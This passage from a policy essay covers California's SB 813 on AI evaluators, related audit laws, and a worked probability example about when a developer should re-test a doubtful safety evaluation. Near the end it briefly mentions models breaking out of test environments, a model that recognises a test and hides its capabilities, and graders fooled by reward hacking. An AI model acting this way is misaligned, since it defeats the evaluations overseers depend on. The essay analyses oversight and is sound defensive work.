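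Section 11 partly answers this objection, because it judges a bank's beliefs at the time the registration statement took effect. Before WorldCom collapsed, its competitors' figures were already available to the banks, and the banks' internal downgrades show what they thought at the time. The ratio also mattered more than a typical figure among the 20, because it measured WorldCom's largest expense and WorldCom itself used it to show how well the company was performing.

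A red flag obliges the bank to inquire, but not to cancel the sale. If the inquiry produces a convincing explanation, the bank can rely on the audit again. A false alarm may take a few questions and a day of an accountant's time to resolve, so a fairly low threshold for red flags is reasonable.

This reply only partly solves the problem. A judge can tell jurors to consider only what the banks knew in 2000 or 2001, but the jurors still know that WorldCom failed. A relying party can protect itself by writing down at the time which figures looked odd, what it asked and why the answers satisfied it. The record also helps an honest critic by showing whether the relying party noticed the problem before the harm occurred.

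### California's retreat from legal protection

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813 in February 2025. Under the version of 26 March, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been an *affirmative defence* against claims for personal injury or property damage, meaning that a defendant would have escaped liability by proving only that the model was certified at the time of the injury. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". The defence would not have covered intentional misconduct.

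Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. The bill's supporters, including academics who work on AI, argued that independent experts could update safety standards faster than a legislature, and that developers would join because certification would reduce their legal risk.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 29 April, raised several objections:

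- **Injured people would bear the loss.** The defence protected deployers as well as developers. If a company noticed serious faults in certified self-driving software and used it anyway, the family of a pedestrian it killed could not recover damages from either company.
- **Deployers would have a reason not to look.** Only intentional misconduct removed the protection, so a company that examined a certified model and found a danger could be worse off than one that never checked.
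- **Developers would do the minimum.** Once a model had its certificate, its developer would gain little by looking for new risks.
- **Certifiers would compete for customers.** They could attract business by lowering their standards.

An opposing coalition of advocacy groups also pointed out that a developer would keep its defence even after the certifier had begun to withdraw the certificate, or the attorney general had begun to remove the certifier's designation. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people who sue companies, said the defence was unnecessary because a developer could already tell a court that it had followed good independent standards, and the court could decide whether they were good enough.

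In response, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the presumption as it stood in the bill's 1 May version. In a lawsuit against a developer over personal injury or property damage, the court would presume the developer had exercised reasonable care if the model was certified at the time of the injury. "Admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption" could overcome it. The presumption didn't cover deployers.

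On its face, that wording would have given developers little protection. A person who sues for negligence normally has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway, and the same evidence could remove the presumption. A court might have demanded stronger evidence before finding it "contrary", but the text didn't require that.

The bill stalled in committee on 23 May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). In October, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned a new version with a different type of legal protection. By January 2026, the summary in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer mentioned a presumption. TechNet, a trade association that opposed the bill, now complained that it "lacks clear incentives".

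The final wording on lawsuits came from amendments that McNerney accepted in an Assembly committee in July. The objections of April 2025 clearly explain why the bill lost the affirmative defence. They explain the later changes less clearly, because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) attributes the July amendments only to "stakeholder feedback". Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit done to a standard identified under the Act "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI.

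Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool that has passed an outside assessment, and the tool sends home a patient who is having a heart attack. The developer had received 40 complaints about the same error and done nothing.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect of the certificate or audit | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | The patient probably loses against both the developer and the hospital |
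| 1 May 2025 | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care | The complaints probably overcome the presumption, and the hospital never had one |
| January 2026 | No effect listed | The ordinary law of negligence applies |
| Signed September 2026 | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive | The court considers the audit along with the complaints, for both defendants |

The final clause can also work against a defendant. If an auditor had warned the developer about missed heart attacks, the patient could use the audit as evidence that the developer knew of the danger. Developers may therefore hesitate to commission voluntary audits. But an audit would be weaker evidence of safety if it could only help the company that paid for it.

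### When an evaluator can lose its designation

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how to designate *independent verification organizations*, the new name for the certifying bodies. These organizations may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. They must also be free of the assessed company's control, which would be harder for some of the evaluators now embedded in AI companies.

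The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These have to take six matters into account. The Act doesn't classify them, but some point to an isolated defect and others to a systemic weakness:

- **Failures to follow appropriate standards.** If a tester skipped one step in one audit, the defect is isolated. If the evaluator's usual method breaks the standard, the weakness is systemic.
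- **Material misrepresentations** in the application, an audit report or a required disclosure. An honest mistake in one report may be isolated. A false claim about staff qualifications is systemic, and so is deliberate falsification, as in the FDA's cases against Mid-Link and SDWH.
- **Conflicts of interest that impair independence.** These are systemic, although a tie to a single client may affect only that client's audits.
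- **Failure to keep adequate documentation.** One missing file is an isolated defect. Habitually poor records are a systemic weakness, and they also prevent anyone from checking the evaluator's other work.
- **Conduct that reasonably calls the evaluator's integrity, objectivity or competence into question.** This points to a systemic weakness, because all its audits depend on these qualities.
- **Lapses in cybersecurity.** A leak of one client's data doesn't make a test score wrong. But a badly configured network that several clients' tests share, like Irregular's, is a systemic weakness.

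The version before the Assembly committee in July had only the first five. The 2025 bill instead let the attorney general revoke a designation if a certifier "systematically" failed to follow its own plan, if its methods had become obsolete, or if a certified model caused significant harm. The coalition of advocacy groups objected that the first of these conditions was too hard to meet, since a certifier could break its plan repeatedly without doing so systematically.

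Dropping harm as a separate ground was sensible. A competent evaluator can certify a model that later hurts someone, and the agency can still examine whether the harm revealed poor work. Dropping the ground about obsolete methods is harder to defend, because AI tests go out of date quickly. An evaluator could follow an old standard faithfully and still report little of use. The agency can address this only by keeping its standards current.

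The Act also has no rule on audits that an evaluator finished before it lost its designation. The EU's AI Act requires certifiers to warn affected providers, and it requires authorities to determine which certificates are still sound. In California, a company that holds such an audit will have to work out for itself whether the reason the evaluator lost its designation affects the audit, unless the agency's procedures address this.

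### Voluntary designation and compulsory audits

No developer has to use one of California's designated evaluators. Senator McNerney calls the framework voluntary and flexible in Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Without legal protection, the main reason to volunteer is that customers, insurers or government buyers may trust an assessed model more. Other laws and proposals rely less on developers' willingness:

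| Measure | Must developers undergo an assessment? | Who approves the evaluators? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | The state designates those that apply | Signed September 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | No, it concerns auditors | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | Companion law to SB 813 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No state licence, but auditors must be qualified | Law since July 2026 |
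| Great American AI Act | Yes, large frontier developers, every six months | CAISI would license them | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Yes, large frontier developers, every six months | The Commerce Department would license them | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 |

The entries for AB 1405 and the FRONTIER AI Act are based on the survey of legislation by Kalkar and colleagues. The survey lists AB 1405 as already enacted. An earlier version of that bill would also have let people report misconduct by AI auditors. Such reports could give a relying party information that neither the auditor nor its client wants to disclose.

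Illinois's law applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where it has not complied, and how well its internal controls work. The report must include the method, the procedures for handling conflicts of interest and the lead auditor's signature. State officials can read the full report, but the public gets only a high-level summary.

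This is an audit of compliance, not a test of whether a model is dangerous. A developer could follow its published safety framework exactly and pass, even if the framework relied on a benchmark full of broken tasks. Under the Great American AI Act, evaluators would also assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate. They would send their results to CAISI, which could refer a developer to the US attorney general for enforcement and suspend or revoke an evaluator's licence.

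The Illinois law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have worked under such standards for decades. In a letter opposing AB 1405, Californian business groups wrote that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standard procedures. They had an interest in avoiding regulation, but the Frontier Model Forum also concedes that technical standards are lacking. A compulsory audit without settled methods can still reveal missing records or broken promises, but it is weaker evidence that a dangerous ability is absent.

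California may designate evaluators first and require audits later. That would give the state time to find out who can do the work, but it would leave the public without compulsory checks in the meantime. Illinois has set a deadline for audits, which creates demand for auditors but may force developers to hire from a small and inexperienced group.

### What a developer could argue in court

None of these laws shows how a court will treat a developer that released a model because of a flawed evaluation. Section 11 covers only securities, and Cote's ruling came from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it even in securities cases. A lawyer could cite WorldCom in a case about AI, but only as an analogy.

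The analogy favours the injured person in one respect. WorldCom's auditor was a licensed professional that had established rules to follow and could be held liable for its own mistakes. If reliance on such an auditor "may not be blind", a developer has less excuse for relying blindly on an evaluator that has no licence or settled standards and whose contract lets the developer review the report.

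On the burden of proof, the developer would be better off than the banks. Under Section 11, the banks had to prove that they had no reason to doubt the audited accounts. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. That may require the evaluator's full report, the test logs and the developer's internal messages about both, and the developer and the evaluator hold most of this evidence.

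## How much re-testing is enough: a worked example

Under the WorldCom ruling, a bank may have to investigate an odd figure, but the ruling doesn't specify how odd the figure must be or how much investigation is enough. A developer that doubts a safety evaluation faces the same questions, and a simple probability calculation can help answer them.

Suppose a developer, Alder, hires an evaluator, Birch, to test whether its new model can hack computer networks. Birch reports that the model succeeded in 15% of its runs, and Alder plans to release it with light safeguards. Alder then learns that target machines crashed during some of Birch's runs for another client, and that Birch counted those runs as failures by the model. If Birch did the same with Alder's model, the 15% is too low. Alder, Birch and all the numbers about them are invented.

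### From a 5% doubt to a 39% doubt

Before the news, Alder put the chance that Birch's evaluation was unsound at 5% (illustrative). How far the news should raise that figure depends on how much more often Alder would hear such news about an unsound evaluation than about a sound one. Alder assumes it would hear such news about 60% of unsound evaluations and 5% of sound ones (both illustrative).

Out of 10,000 such evaluations, 500 would be unsound and 9,500 sound. The flag would appear for 300 of the unsound ones and 475 of the sound ones, so 300 of the 775 flagged evaluations would be unsound, or about 39%. The same calculation as a formula is:

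(0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.39

Birch's evaluation is still more likely to be sound than not, but the chance that it is unsound has risen almost eightfold.

A weaker flag raises the chance of unsoundness much less. Suppose Alder had heard only that Birch once corrected an answer key for another client. Careful evaluators also correct mistakes, so Alder might expect such news for 30% of sound evaluations and, as before, 60% of unsound ones (illustrative figures). The chance of unsoundness then rises only to 9.5%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about tests of models. An evaluator learns nothing from an attack that works on 90% of dangerous models if it also works on 90% of acceptable ones.

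Hearing nothing is weak evidence that the test is sound. Under Alder's original assumptions, it would have lowered the chance that the test is unsound from 5% to about 2%. But if Birch never tells its clients about faults it finds in other clients' tests, Alder would hear nothing whether or not the test was sound, and the figure should stay at 5%.

### How many runs to check

Alder can ask Birch for the logs of its own tests and read some of them. If a share *f* of the runs is faulty and Alder reads *n* runs chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty run is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, Alder needs:

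*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *f*)

If 5% of the runs are faulty, Alder must read 59. If 1% are faulty, it must read 299.

If Alder finds no crashes in 59 runs, it can be 95% confident that crashes affected no more than about 5% of all runs. Alder may then still be able to rely on Birch's score. Even if the model would have succeeded in every crashed run, its true success rate would be at most about 20% instead of 15%. Alder then only has to decide whether a 20% success rate would call for stronger safeguards.

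Plant-health inspectors face the same problem when they open only some of the boxes in a shipment. The International Plant Protection Convention's *A Practical Manual of Methodologies for Sampling of Consignments* gives 95% as the usual confidence level and 0.1% to 1% of units as the infestation rate inspectors should be able to detect. To detect a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence, they need a sample of 2,995 units. The manual assumes that inspectors notice every pest in the units they examine. The same assumption is optimistic for people reading long AI transcripts, who can miss problems.

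The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but a crashed machine may ruin a whole batch, and runs of the same task tend to fail in the same way. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) explains the usual correction, which is to multiply the sample size by a *design effect* of 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ, where *b* is the number of units taken from each group and ρ measures how similar the units in a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If Alder reads ten runs from each task and ρ is 0.1 (illustrative), the design effect is 1.9, and the 299 runs become about 570. If a crash always ruins the whole batch, ρ is 1, and reading 59 runs from one batch reveals no more than reading one.

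### Why samples miss rare environment faults

A score changes little if only a few runs are faulty, but a single run that breaks out of the test environment can harm an outsider. In its first review, Anthropic found six runs with break-ins among 141,006. For a 95% chance of including at least one of the six, a random sample would have needed about 55,400 runs, or 39% of the total. Each of the six has about a 61% chance of falling outside a sample that large, and 0.61⁶ is about 0.05. (The earlier formula gives about 70,400, because it treats the supply of runs as unlimited.)

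Even that figure holds only if the reader recognises every break-in. A reader who noticed only half would need to read about 110,800 runs. A sample also can't include a run that is missing from the list, as the January break-in's run was.

Checking the setup directly takes far less work. If a configuration leaves every run connected to the internet, one attempt to load an outside web page will reveal it, no matter how rarely models use the connection. Anthropic has also since introduced real-time monitors that cover every run instead of a sample.

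Alder should therefore check directly that the target machines are working and that the network is sealed. Reading a sample of runs is still useful for finding common faults nobody thought to look for, but it is a poor way to rule out rare ones.

### Three evaluations with one fault

Agreement among three evaluators protects Alder less if their evaluations can share a fault. If each evaluation has a 5% chance of being unsound (an illustrative figure) and their faults are independent, the chance that all three are unsound is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%, which is one in 8,000. But if all three evaluators rent the same test environment, and a fault in it decides whether all three evaluations are sound, the chance is 5%, or one in 20, and the two extra evaluations give Alder no protection against that fault.

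Evaluators can also share some faults but not others. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance of a shared fault that makes all three evaluations unsound, and that each evaluation's total chance of being unsound is still 5%. The chance that all three are unsound is then about 1%, roughly 80 times as high as if they were independent. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared fault, so Alder would gain more from finding out what the evaluators have in common than from hiring a fourth evaluator.

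Evaluators with separate offices and machines may still use similar AI models to grade answers, and those models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often produced a different one. These were multiple-choice questions about law, so the figures don't carry over directly to grading a hacking test.

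Choosing better graders may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Agreement between graders can't expose a shared error either, because an error that all of them make shifts their average score without causing any disagreement (*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, 2026).

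Comparing evaluators two at a time is also not enough, because the figures for pairs don't determine how often all the evaluations are unsound together. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three evaluations is unsound 5% of the time and any given pair is unsound together 1% of the time. All three could then be unsound together 1% of the time, if the third is unsound whenever the other two are, or never, if the third is always sound in those cases.

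### The rule for re-testing

Alder should re-test when the expected benefit is greater than the cost:

chance of unsoundness × chance that re-testing reveals it × loss avoided > cost of re-testing

A model may be safe even if its evaluation was unsound, so the estimate of the loss avoided has to allow for that. Suppose, for illustration, that if Birch's evaluation is unsound, there is a one in ten chance that the model would cause $100 million of harm, which Alder would prevent if it knew. The average loss avoided is then $10 million. Suppose also that a re-test by a different evaluator costs $1 million and has a 70% chance of revealing a fault if there is one.

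| What Alder knows | Chance of unsoundness | Expected benefit of re-testing | Worth $1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing against Birch | 5% | $350,000 | No |
| Birch corrected an answer key | 9.5% | About $670,000 | No |
| Birch counted crashes as failures | 39% | About $2.7 million | Yes |

Alder should re-test after the news about the crashes, but it should try any cheaper checks first. If asking Birch for its machine logs costs $20,000 and has a 50% chance (illustrative) of revealing a fault if there is one, the expected benefit is about $1.9 million. If the logs look clean, the chance of unsoundness falls from 39% to 24%. A re-test that is still 70% likely to find a remaining fault then has an expected benefit of about $1.7 million, so Alder should pay for that too.

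Alder can measure the 70% instead of guessing it. Kaur recommends a *positive control*, which means running the test on a model known to have the dangerous skill. If that model also fails, the test can't detect the skill, and a low score for Alder's model is no evidence that it lacks the skill. Kaur reports that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often the test detects the skill in them. The measured rate will overstate how often the test detects the skill in a model that recognises the test and hides what it can do.

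### When nobody knows the starting figure

The 5% is the least well supported number in the example, because evaluators have no public record of how often their work proves unsound. Estimates from other fields vary widely. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests roughly a one-in-10 or one-in-100 chance of error in the safety assessment of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. With a starting figure of 10%, the news about the crashes would raise Alder's doubt to 57%. With 1%, it would raise it to only 11%, and the re-test would no longer be worth $1 million.

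Alder can partly avoid this problem by working backwards. The re-test is worth its price if the chance of unsoundness is above 14%, and a flag this strong raises the chance past 14% if it started above about 1.4%. So Alder only needs to decide whether Birch's evaluations are unsound more often than about one time in 70. That still takes judgement, but it is easier than choosing between 3% and 8%.

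Applying the rule to one evaluation at a time can also make the total risk look too small. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined a small part of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Being 95% confident in its overall claim required 99.3% confidence in each of seven components. For illustration, if Alder's case for release has seven necessary parts, each with an independent 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that all seven are sound is only about 70%.

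### When the loss is extreme

For catastrophic risks, the chance that an assessment is flawed can matter more than the risk it estimates. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported figure. A flaw could also mean the danger is lower than reported, but the reported chance is so close to zero that almost any other value is higher.

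The re-testing rule is almost impossible to satisfy when losses are this large. If, for illustration, the loss avoided were $1 trillion and the other figures stayed the same, Alder should keep re-testing until the chance of unsoundness fell below one in 700,000. Starting from 39%, that would take 11 clean, independent re-tests in a row. But the chance that all 11 share a blind spot is surely greater than one in 700,000.

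Kaur reaches a similar limit by calculating how many trials without a harmful answer a regulator would need to justify releasing a model. Suppose the regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to give harmful answers at an unacceptable rate or at half that rate. If the unacceptable rate is 1%, 915 trials are enough. If it is 0.01%, the regulator needs 92,097, and at 0.001% it needs about 921,000, far more than the 100,000 that Kaur treats as feasible.

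A test that better distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones is more useful than a longer test. In another of Kaur's illustrations, an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 harmless answers to fixed prompts when the unacceptable rate is 0.1%. But the whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert tries. If the best tests can't reduce the doubt enough, the developer has to limit the possible loss by restricting access or not releasing the model.

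### When the re-test repeats the flaw

Suppose Alder saves money by asking Birch to rerun the same tasks on the same machines. If the machines crash again and Birch again counts the crashes as failures, the second score will closely match the first. The chance of revealing the fault might be, for illustration, 10% instead of 70%, which reduces the expected benefit to about $390,000.

The match could also mislead Alder. If Alder believed that the re-test had a 70% chance of finding the fault, a clean result would lower its doubt from 39% to 16%, and Alder might release the model. But the true chance is 10%, so its doubt should fall only to 36%.

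Alder should therefore pay for an evaluator with its own tasks, harness and machines, and ask it to include a positive control. Alder itself has to check the copy of the model it supplies, because any fault there, such as sending an older version, will affect even that evaluator's results.
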